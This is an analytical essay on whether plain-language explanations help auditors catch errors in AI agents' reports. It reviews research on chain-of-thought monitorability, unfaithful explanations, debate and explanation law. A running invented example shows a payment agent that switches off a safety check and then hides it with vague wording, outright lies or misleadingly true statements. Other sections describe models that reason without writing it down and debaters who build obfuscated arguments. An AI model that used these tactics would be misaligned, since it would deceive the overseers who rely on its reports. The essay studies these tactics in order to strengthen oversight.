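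The effect of plain language on credibility is hard to remove. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 people animated summaries of four scientific studies. Those who watched plain-language versions found the studies more credible and felt better able to evaluate them. First watching a video designed to counter this bias made no difference. Salzmann and colleagues also describe an experiment with texts making false but plausible claims, some labelled as disputed by fact-checkers. The label made readers more sceptical, but the easy texts remained more persuasive than the difficult ones. Telling auditors to be careful with clear reports is therefore unlikely to be enough.

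There are two likely causes. Readers may assume a topic is simple because the text about it is. Text that is easy to read may also feel familiar, and people tend to believe what feels familiar.

Padding a report with technical detail would not protect auditors from misplaced trust, because difficult text can impress people too. Salzmann and colleagues report that in some studies, readers found texts with scientific features, such as references and details of method, more credible. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Steyvers and colleagues, *What large language models know and what people think they know*, as evidence that explanations can raise confidence in wrong answers even when they add no information.

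Most of the experiments on easiness measured belief and confidence, not whether readers could tell true claims from false ones. Their results resemble those in the invented example, where the plainer explanation made the auditor accept more right answers and more wrong ones. If nearly all of an agent's reports are true, most of that extra trust is deserved, but the auditor also accepts more of the few false reports it is there to catch.

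Easy reading may also lead people to neglect other evidence, as the American Accounting Association reported of the experiment with 203 people playing investors. Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp asked them to assess an invented sporting-goods company from a press release, which gave the same financial data in a more or less readable version. They could also look at three outside opinions, which were either all favourable or all unfavourable. Their average ratings of the company, on an 11-point scale, were:

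| Press release | Favourable outside opinions | Unfavourable outside opinions |
|---|---|---|
| More readable | 6.90 | 6.80 |
| Less readable | 6.91 | 6.10 |

Unfavourable outside opinions lowered the company's rating by 0.81 points when its own release was hard to read, but by only 0.10 when it was easy to read. The readable release also produced higher ratings among the 75 participants who never opened the outside opinions.

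A clear report could lead an auditor to give less weight to outside sources, such as system logs, test results and complaints from other teams, or not to open them. But we can't tell from the experiment which investors judged the company better, because there was no correct rating. Those who read the difficult release may have given one-sided opinions too much weight. The readable version also had subheadings and shorter blocks of text, so its wording may explain only part of the effect.

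### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments set a reading level for explanations and then counted the errors auditors caught. Zhu and colleagues cut repetition, Vasconcelos and colleagues replaced directions with pictures, and Zhou and colleagues changed the layout. The easiness experiments changed the vocabulary, but they mostly measured what readers believed.

A direct test with people would have to be much larger than the study of 19 students. Suppose auditors catch 60 percent of wrong answers with the original explanations and 50 percent with plain ones. An experimenter would need about 385 judgements of wrong answers for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The students made only about 76 in each condition. The real number needed is higher, because judgements by the same person or about the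 same answer tend to be similar.

The auditors in such a test should also have access to the logs, and the experimenter should record how often they open them. If plain reports make auditors open the logs less often, an experiment that gives them only the report would miss some of the harm.

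## Should the requirement cover a model's working or only its finished explanation?

Besides the logs, an auditor may be able to read the model's working, the text it writes before it answers. In the payment example, the working might include the line "The check keeps failing on refunds, so switch it off and let reconciliation catch the odd ones." An agent could write that and still submit Version C, "I made the system handle errors better." A developer might want the working to be plain too, since it is closer to what the agent did.

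A model uses its working to reach the answer, so requiring plain language in the working could make the answer worse. It could also teach the model to write its working for the reader. A rule that covers only the finished explanation avoids both risks, because the explanation can be written after the model has reached its answer, but it may not accurately reflect how the model got there.

On present evidence, it is better to require plain language only in the finished explanation. When researchers scored the working of leading models in 2025, most of it was already readable. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and a rule about wording can't fix that.

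### What a rule on the working could cost

The closest evidence on accuracy is the legibility tax in Kirchner and colleagues' game, where the prover had to solve the problem and convince the verifier in the same text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also cites experiments in which a model's accuracy fell when researchers asked it to explain itself, or even when they just added "Please answer this question" to the prompt.

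The model might also ignore the rule. In 2026, OpenAI published research titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The company finds this reassuring, presumably because a model that can't control its working can't easily clean it up for a monitor. But a model that writes its working in plain English on request may also be able to leave things out of it. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over its working.

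Rewarding a model in training for readable working is riskier than instructing it to write readably. The model may learn to write what readers like to see, and its working may then reveal less about how it reached the answer. Kim and Lee's split between solver and translator avoids this by making the reader's version a separate text. Writing a full answer first and then a plain one does the same.

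### How readable is working without a rule?

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to score the working of five models from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is how readable the working is, and coverage is whether it contains every step the user would need to reach the same answer.

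The study used only difficult questions, because a model may not need its working to answer an easy one, and the text could then be a justification made up afterwards. It also used only correct answers, so that a model's confusion on problems it couldn't solve would not affect the scores.

Average legibility ranged from 97.3 to 99.9 percent of the maximum, and coverage from 95.3 to 99.4 percent. To test the scoring, the researchers deliberately damaged some of the working. When they deleted an important step, coverage fell, but the remaining text often kept a high legibility score.

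These scores provide little evidence about wrong answers and bad actions, the cases that matter most to an auditor. The judge was also one of the strongest models of its time, so it may have followed steps that would confuse a weaker reader.

Jose (2025) reported much worse results for one of the same models, DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. GPT-4o rated DeepSeek-R1's working on 100 graduate-level science questions. At least a fifth of the samples scored 7 or more for illegibility, and many were gibberish. When another researcher repeated the test with a different company hosting the model, no sample scored above 5, and the share of wrong answers fell from 40 to 29 percent. The gibberish probably came from a faulty set-up at the first host. Jose has accepted that the paper's evidence doesn't support some of its conclusions.

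Strange working can also come from the model itself rather than a faulty host. OpenAI's o3 learned to write phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A plain-language rule might catch such text, but so would a simple check for nonsense, which doesn't require the model to write in a particular style.

### Can a weaker model follow the working?

Roytburg and colleagues replaced the strong judge with weak models that had to use the working. They call their measure transfer utility, and it works like this:

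1. A strong model solves a problem and writes out its working.
2. The researchers cut the working off at many points, from the first 2 percent of its steps up to the full text.
3. A weak model receives the problem and the partial working, and tries to finish the solution.
4. The weak model's success rate, averaged over all the cut-off points, is the transfer utility.

In symbols, if μ(*x*) is the success rate after the first *x* percent of the steps, and *X* is the set of cut-off points, then

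Transfer utility = (1 ÷ |*X*|) × Σ μ(*x*)

Here is an invented example with four cut-off points:

| Working | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | All of it | Transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelled out | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Terse | 10% | 10% | 20% | 80% | 30% |

The weak model does almost equally well with either text once it has the whole thing. But the terse working helps it little until the end, which suggests that the working leaves out steps.

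Working that gave the answer in its first line would also score well, so the researchers added a second measure. It records where in the working the weak model first gets each problem right and how evenly those points are spread. The score is 0 if the points are all in the same place and 1 if they are spread evenly over the whole text.

Twelve open models each attempted 7,033 problems, producing 84,396 pieces of working. The problems came from three datasets: 5,000 from maths competitions, 1,585 logic puzzles from law school admission tests, and 448 graduate-level science questions. The weak models were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated transfer utility only on problems that all twelve models had solved.

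The six models with the shortest working ranked in the bottom six for transfer utility. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens (word pieces) and came seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and came second. The ranking stayed fairly similar after adjustment for length (a correlation of 0.73), so length doesn't explain all of it. Still, a rule that shortened working would probably remove steps that a weaker reader needs.

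More accurate models also tended to have lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that current training produces working that serves strong models but is hard for weaker ones to learn from.

This result depends heavily on two models from one developer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B were the most accurate of the twelve models but ranked 11th and 9th for transfer. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the third most accurate and ranked first for transfer. The correlation between accuracy and transfer, calculated from the published rankings, is only about −0.17, and it is +0.27 without the two OpenAI models. How a developer trains a model may therefore matter more for transfer than how capable the model is.

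The results for GPT-OSS-120B also show how much the choice of reader matters. In Emmons and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave GPT-OSS-120B's working 99.7 percent for legibility and 96.7 percent for coverage. Yet weak models got less help from that working than from the working of ten other models.

Because an auditor has to judge a solution rather than finish it, the researchers asked weak models whether complete pieces of working were correct. Some contained planted errors, and others contained the strong models' own mistakes.

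On maths, higher transfer utility was associated with better checking. Weak models were more often right when they flagged working as wrong (correlations of 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones), and they caught more of the errors. On the logic puzzles with planted errors, they raised fewer false alarms but did not catch more errors. On the science questions, transfer utility gave no benefit after adjusting for length. The researchers attribute this to the weak models lacking the facts needed to check scientific claims, which spelled-out reasoning doesn't supply. An auditor who doesn't know whether the second team can recall a payment would have the same difficulty checking the agent's working, however clear each step was.

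The study did not test human readers, and it can't show that raising a model's transfer utility would make its errors easier to catch. But it suggests that developers' usual training won't raise transfer utility by accident. Among correct answers, transfer utility was almost unrelated to the scores from three reward models, which score answers during training.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

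A plain-language requirement can't clarify a reasoning step that isn't in the text. Developers' reports from 2026 suggest that missing steps are becoming more common.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitorability here means how well a reader can use a model's working to detect particular things about its behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that Astra did significantly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

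*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. It also found that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. So the drop in visible reasoning doesn't mean that Astra misbehaves more, but an auditor would find it harder to tell whether it does.

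Anthropic has seen a similar change. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Pachocki and colleagues expect the trend to continue, with more intelligent models becoming harder to monitor through their written working. They base this on two imperfect proxies for monitorability, a model's ability to reason without written working and its ability to control that working. They found that models reason better without written working when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect.

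Emmons and colleagues' near-perfect scores, particularly for coverage, may therefore no longer hold for the best models. Their method assumes that a hard question forces a model to write out its reasoning, and a question that was hard enough in 2025 may be too easy now. If a payment agent can decide to switch off a check without writing down why, its working could be short and plain but useless to the auditor.

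### Do explanations match what drove the answer?

If working often lacks the real reasons, the auditor has to rely more on the finished explanation. Several studies give grounds for distrusting both.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working only 25 percent of the time, and in DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Someone who reads a model's working may therefore still not learn what caused its answer.

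These experiments show that an explanation can omit the cause of an answer. They are less useful for estimating how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations likely to produce it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also object that tests like these look for weaknesses that disappear as models improve. A model that the trick no longer affects will pass, whether or not its explanations are faithful. Another common method removes words from the input and compares the model's answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* criticises this method as unsuitable for explanations a model gives of itself.

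Mayne and colleagues instead tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first would decide about a similar patient, who differs in at most two details, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation accurately describes how the first model decided, the second prediction should be right more often.

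The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor's accuracy rises from 70 to 76 percent, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.30, or 20 percent.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37 percent of the possible improvement. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about the model that an outsider couldn't work out from its answer.

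But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on, explaining that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The explanation was plain and sounded reasonable, but an auditor would have needed the swapped case to see that it was wrong.

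Most of the misleading explanations did not look like attempts to hide a bias. When models predicted people's incomes, a change in education level made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly had trouble putting their reasoning into words. If so, requiring even simpler words could make some explanations less faithful, because the model would have fewer ways to describe how several factors combine.

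The researchers reached the same overall conclusion when they gave the predictors the model's working instead of its finished explanation. This weakens the case for extending a plain-language requirement to the working, because the finished explanation is also informative and requiring plain language there is less likely to affect the answer.

Predicting yes-or-no answers about a patient or an employee is very different from auditing an agent, though, because an auditor of the payment system wants to know what the agent did on one particular job. An explanation can also improve predictions without giving the real cause. Suppose an agent holds payments from new accounts but explains that it holds large ones. If new accounts mostly make large payments, the false explanation will still help an auditor predict the agent's decisions.

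### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can also try to read the model's internal activity without relying on what it writes. This activity is made up of long lists of numbers called activations. Earlier tools could find patterns in them, but Anthropic notes that trained researchers still had to interpret the results. Newer tools give their results in ordinary sentences.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a natural language autoencoder from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation, a list of numbers from inside the model, into a written description. The second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers trained both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, on the theory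 that if the second copy can do this, the description must contain the information in the activation.

They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

Fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. The tools scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions left out a fair amount of the activity.

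This goal doesn't require the description to be readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained them on ordinary summaries of text, then penalised them for moving too far from that style.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". According to the description, before the model began the line, it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into numbers and added it to the model's activity. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time, so the description had partly captured something that affected its writing.

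The method also revealed things that the model had not written down. In an audit before the release of Opus 4.6, descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers couldn't check this directly. But the belief appeared in the descriptions more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions were accurate.

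The main danger for an auditor is that the descriptions contain invented details. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, for example, the description may name a king who isn't in the text. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. An auditor who didn't know this might believe a clear, specific sentence that was false. The auditor couldn't tell from the wording alone whether "The agent knows the check is off" was a real finding or an invented detail.

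Other tools give shorter readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for listing the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. The method picks up intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than the earlier version, but they present the work as preliminary.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that concern about declining monitorability makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods for inspecting a model's internal activity directly. An auditor could use written descriptions of that activity to decide which parts of the logs to check first, especially when the model's working is short. But as long as the descriptions can contain invented details, the auditor can't use them to confirm that a plain explanation is faithful.

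## How would a requirement have to be written to make hiding harder?

For now, the auditor depends on what the requirement makes the agent write, and on having something to compare it with. A rule that covers only wording leaves the agent in the payment example several ways to hide the switched-off check:

- It can be too vague to mention the check, as in Version C: "I made the system handle errors better."
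- It can lie. "The check on odd payments is still on" has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 0.8, which is lower than the honest Version B's 1.6.
- It can mislead with true statements, such as "The check caught every odd payment in my tests. Another team looks at odd payments too." Both sentences are true if the agent ran its tests before it switched the check off.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes similar tactics in experiments where people argued about physics questions in front of a judge. Debaters defending wrong answers gave evasive replies, used ambiguous words, and made true claims with misleading implications. The researchers changed the rules to deal with each tactic, but then found another they could not prevent.

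### An error hidden among simple steps

The experiments were a trial run for AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Each debater can attack one part of the other's argument, then one part of the reply, and so on until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to settle. This works only if the honest debater can find the faulty part.

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, but in which neither can find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it has smaller prime factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that they exist can say:

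> It has no prime factor below X. It has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these sentences is false, but not which one. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater can split each range into smaller ranges and make the same claim about each, still in short, plain sentences.

The researchers doubt that this example would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether they exist. But they could build less obvious arguments of this kind for every physics question they studied. The debater supports an answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. After enough rounds, a wrong answer rests on many reasonable-sounding claims, and even the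 debater doesn't know which are false.

An agent could produce a report like this without intending to. Suppose it moves a company's payment records to a new system in 1,000 steps, describes each step in one simple sentence, and gets one step wrong. If an auditor checks 50 steps at random, there is a 95 percent chance that all 50 are correct and the auditor can't tell the report from a flawless one.

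*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which nobody has to find the error. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. The models break that claim down in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimates are, provided it names the right direction.

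If the estimator suspects that one of 100 claims is false, it can give each a 1 percent chance of being false. A prover that doesn't know where the error is can't point to an estimate that is far off, so it gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

The drawback is that the estimator can cast doubt on sound arguments too. If a conclusion needs all 100 claims to be true, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being false, the conclusion has only a 37 percent chance of holding. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that survives small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such an argument stable and measure its fragility with a number, ρ. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

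Probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

If a conclusion needs all 100 claims, ρ is 100. It is much lower if the conclusion has more evidence than it needs. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, so ρ is 4.

The method rejects correct arguments that are too fragile because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. The paper describes this as erring on the side of safety. Its main theorem also had to be corrected because an earlier version defined stability wrongly.

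*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a follow-up by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), shows when spot checks are enough. Suppose a model counts two thirds of the papers on a subject as supporting its claim, when fewer than half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers it counted as support must be miscounted. One random check among them has at least a 25 percent chance of exposing this, and ten independent checks have at least a 94 percent chance. But if the model counts 50 of 99 papers as support, a single miscounted paper could reverse the result, so someone has to check all 50. In the debate that Li, Xun and colleagues designed, the opponent can win just by showing that an argument is this fragile. They also proved that no method can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and using the answers.

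These are mathematical results, and it is an open question how often real conclusions have stable arguments behind them. Still, they suggest that important conclusions in agents' reports should rest on several independent checks where possible. The agent that moved the payment records could run last month's payments through both systems and compare the totals, then have another team trace a sample of accounts. An auditor would learn more from those two results than from 1,000 plain sentences. These checks take extra work, and some sound conclusions depend on every step of the argument.

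### Does a plain statement commit its author?

A defender of plain-language requirements could reply that plain wording deters lying by making it riskier, since a plain statement is easy to refute. If the agent writes "The check on odd payments is still on" when the check is off, anyone who can see the settings can prove it wrong in seconds. The agent that wrote Version A, however, can later point to the word "deferred" and say that it disclosed the change.

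In an Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court papers call CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it sent her showed very good credit, despite the refusal.

The company's answer was definite enough for CK to see that it contradicted the refusal she knew about. A vaguer answer would have given her nothing to compare with the refusal. But she still couldn't tell how the company had really assessed her. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the case reached the EU's highest court.

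A plain statement helps an auditor only if it is definite and can be tested against independent evidence. It deters lying only if the author also faces consequences when a lie is discovered. Version C isn't definite, because nearly any change to the system could count as handling errors "better".

Barnes and Christiano designed a way to deal with such ambiguity. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since. The debater therefore has to settle the details in advance, because if it waits to pick the most convenient meaning, it risks contradicting its copy.

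An auditor could fairly easily question a saved copy of the AI agent that wrote Version C, which would be impossible with a company manager. The auditor could ask, "Can an odd payment now go out before anyone has looked at it?" Saved copies are less useful for finding an error spread over 1,000 steps, because the agent doesn't know where the error is and can answer every question honestly and consistently without revealing it.

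### What the law already requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to use "clear and plain language" when they explain how they use people's data. When a fully automated decision has a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, that person is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The main ruling on what this means is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which arose from CK's case. The court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so the explanation has to be faithful as well as readable. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must still explain its system even if the system is complex.

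The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far their result would have changed with different data. A lender could write, for example, "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for another year." This explanation is plain, and someone with access to the system can test it by changing that one detail and running the assessment again.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose much more, including the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let CK check all this, the company would also have had to provide scores from the six months before and the six months after hers.

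The Court of Justice did not adopt that list as a minimum. Most customers would struggle to use a formula and a year of other people's scores, but an auditor could use them to recalculate CK's score and check whether the company had treated her like everyone else.

But other people's scores are personal data, and the formula may be a trade secret. The court held that a company objecting on these grounds must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The GDPR also lets authorities demand any information they need for their work. In effect, EU law gives the affected person a plain account and the authority access to the details behind it.

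The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation from the organisation that uses an AI system. The Act requires the explanation to be "clear and meaningful" and to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR*.

Britain has loosened its version of the GDPR but kept the duty to explain. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the rules for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026). Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the changes as a move from a ban with exceptions to a right of challenge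 with safeguards.

Draft guidance in the ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) tells organisations to use clear and plain language and to avoid overly technical accounts of algorithms or code. Organisations should describe what information they use, why it matters to the decision, how they process it and how the decision may affect the person. In one example, an online shop gives customers a short summary of how it decides whether to offer credit, with a link to more detail.

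In the United States, the rules vary by state. Regulations that California's privacy agency finalised in 2025 give people a right to a plain-language explanation of how an automated system used their data in a significant decision. Businesses must comply by January 2027. Other state laws cover developers of the most capable models. California already requires these developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

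The rights to an explanation mainly serve the people affected by decisions. CK needed enough information to contest one decision, while an auditor needs to know whether the same fault affects thousands of people. Even if every customer received a plain and accurate letter, a pattern such as low scores for everyone in one district could go unnoticed. The state laws on model developers come closer to meeting an auditor's needs, but they cover a company's safety practices, not an agent's account of one job.

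### Name the reader and list the facts

A requirement can start by specifying who must be able to understand the explanation. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes staff who use an AI system, people affected by its decisions, and auditors or external reviewers, and notes that each group may need different detail. For the payment system, the reader might be "a finance manager who has never worked on payments software". This description is more useful than "grade 8" because the writer can work out from it which terms to explain. But other readers, such as a payments engineer, may need their own version.

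Naming the reader isn't enough. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, had 194 graduate students write explanations for an AI tool that screens people for diabetic eye disease. Most students on the course had experience in software or data science. All of them received a policy calling for plain language, and some received a longer version that also listed the facts to include and set an eighth-grade reading level for untrained readers.

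In the first experiment, 124 students chose their own readers and assessed their own compliance. The wording of the policy made little difference to what they wrote. In the second, the researchers told 70 students to write for nurses and patients, gave each of them the detailed list, and graded them on whether they followed it.

Grading improved compliance with almost every requirement, but not with the plain-language ones. The researchers judged that readers would need knowledge of machine learning to understand 87.7 percent of the patient explanations in the first experiment and 85.7 percent in the second. Across both experiments, only four explanations of individual results met the eighth-grade level.

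The list of facts worked better. With grading, more explanations covered how people would use the tool in practice, the only significant improvement in quality. The researchers think that even students who only wanted to meet the requirements had to consider possible harms and how people could report them. McClane's study of the SEC rule similarly found that investors' lack of information was more closely tied to generic content than to style. However, the students had no medical experts to consult, and the researchers judged the explanations themselves without testing them on nurses or patients. Writing plainly is also easier for language models than it was for these students.

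For the payment system, the list could take the form of questions:

A requirement could make hiding harder by making the AI list the safeguards it switched off, weakened or bypassed, or write "none" if there were none. The AI would also have to report what can happen now that could not happen before, which tests it ran, whether it changed anything afterwards, what failed, and what it did not check.

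Version C answers none of these questions. To keep hiding the switched-off check, the agent would have to write "none" under question 1, and the system's settings would prove that false. The list turns an omission into a definite lie, as the argument about commitment requires. Question 3 exposes the misleading report about tests the agent ran before switching the check off.

A fixed list of questions, like fixed questions in training, could miss a deleted backup unless the agent treated the backup as a safeguard. Adding questions makes reports longer and encourages stock answers.

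A requirement could have software record every file, setting and permission that changed, and make the agent account for each one. Nobody would then need to predict that an agent might, for example, delete a backup. But a job lasting several hours could involve thousands of changes, so the agent would have to group them, and a group called "error handling" could hide a change to a safety check. The requirement could therefore call for a separate entry for any change to a listed safeguard.

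### Keep a record that the agent did not write

Keeping the full technical record beside a plain report lets a person or a second model, like the verifier in Mermigkis and colleagues' framework, look for anything the report leaves out. Writing a full answer first has the same advantage.

The record should come from software that logs events automatically. If the agent writes it, the auditor has only a longer explanation from the same source. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that a check is only as good as the independence of what it relies on, and that another language model's answer isn't independent, because it may share the first model's errors. The paper is mainly conceptual, but the point fits the payment example. Two models might both assume that a later review makes it safe to switch off the check, whereas a log would record that the check was switched off at 14:05.

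Yin also distinguishes confirming what someone has proposed from showing that nothing is missing. Suppose a student says that the solution to *x*² = 4 is 2. Putting 2 into the equation confirms that it works, but doesn't reveal that −2 works too. Similarly, a verifier that only checks each sentence of a report against the log would pass a report that was true but incomplete. It also needs to go through the log and check that the report mentions each important event.

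Keeping the record has several drawbacks. It may contain customers' data or trade secrets, so the company has to control who sees it, perhaps by reserving parts of it for a regulator, as in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. Someone also has to store it and protect it from the agent. Auditors may not open it, especially if the plain report seems clear. A requirement could make them look up at least one fact in the record for each report, but this would take some of the time plain language was meant to save.

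### Let auditors ask questions

Questions can narrow a large problem to something an auditor can settle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate between two models about a large change to a program. The critic claims that a function gives the wrong result. The defender traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to how one piece of outside software behaves. The defender cites the software's documentation, and the critic replies that the company is running a different version. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

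An auditor questioning a single agent has no second model to show them where to look, unlike in that example. Zhang and colleagues review experiments in which a judge either questioned one adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time, or watched two advisers argue opposite sides. Judges were less accurate with a single adviser. With human advisers, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

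This suggests giving the auditor a second model to find faults, along with access to the logs. It would cost more, and the auditor could still choose the wrong side. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) warns that when a question has no objective answer, a language model judge may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones. Whether the change was "reasonable" may be such a question, unlike whether an odd payment can leave before review.

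### Test with planted errors

A requirement could replace the reading grade with a target for how many faults auditors catch. The company would prepare jobs where it knows the facts, plant a fault in some of them, and have auditors judge the agent's reports under normal time limits. The rule might require auditors to catch at least 80 percent of the planted faults and approve at least 90 percent of the sound jobs. The second target stops auditors from passing the test by rejecting everything.

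The test must also include jobs where the agent tries to hide the fault, as in Kirchner and colleagues' game. If the agent openly reports every planted fault, a high score shows that auditors understand honest reports, but not that the format makes faults harder to hide.

Such a test costs far more to run than a readability formula, and a small one gives imprecise results. If auditors catch 40 of 50 planted faults, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 67 to 89 percent. The planted faults may also differ from those that occur in practice, and an agent that recognises a test may write more openly than usual. Companies would need to keep changing the faults so that developers couldn't train their agents to report only those.

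Still, a test of this kind directly measures whether auditors can catch faults, which is the purpose of the requirement. It can also settle arguments about wording. If auditors catch more faults when a report uses the word "reconciliation", the word should stay, even if it worsens the report's readability grade.

### When a computer can check every step

In mathematics, AI systems now write proofs in Lean that auditors can trust without reading, because a computer checks each step. In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, with a Lean proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). About 45 percent of the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI posted that month included proof code that a computer could check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

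Having a computer check every step of a proof removes the obfuscated arguments problem for the proof itself. If a proof has a million necessary steps, an error in any one of them breaks it, so an auditor who checked only a sample would learn very little. Because the computer checks them all, the steps don't need to be readable, and requiring them to be in plain language would have drawbacks and no benefit.

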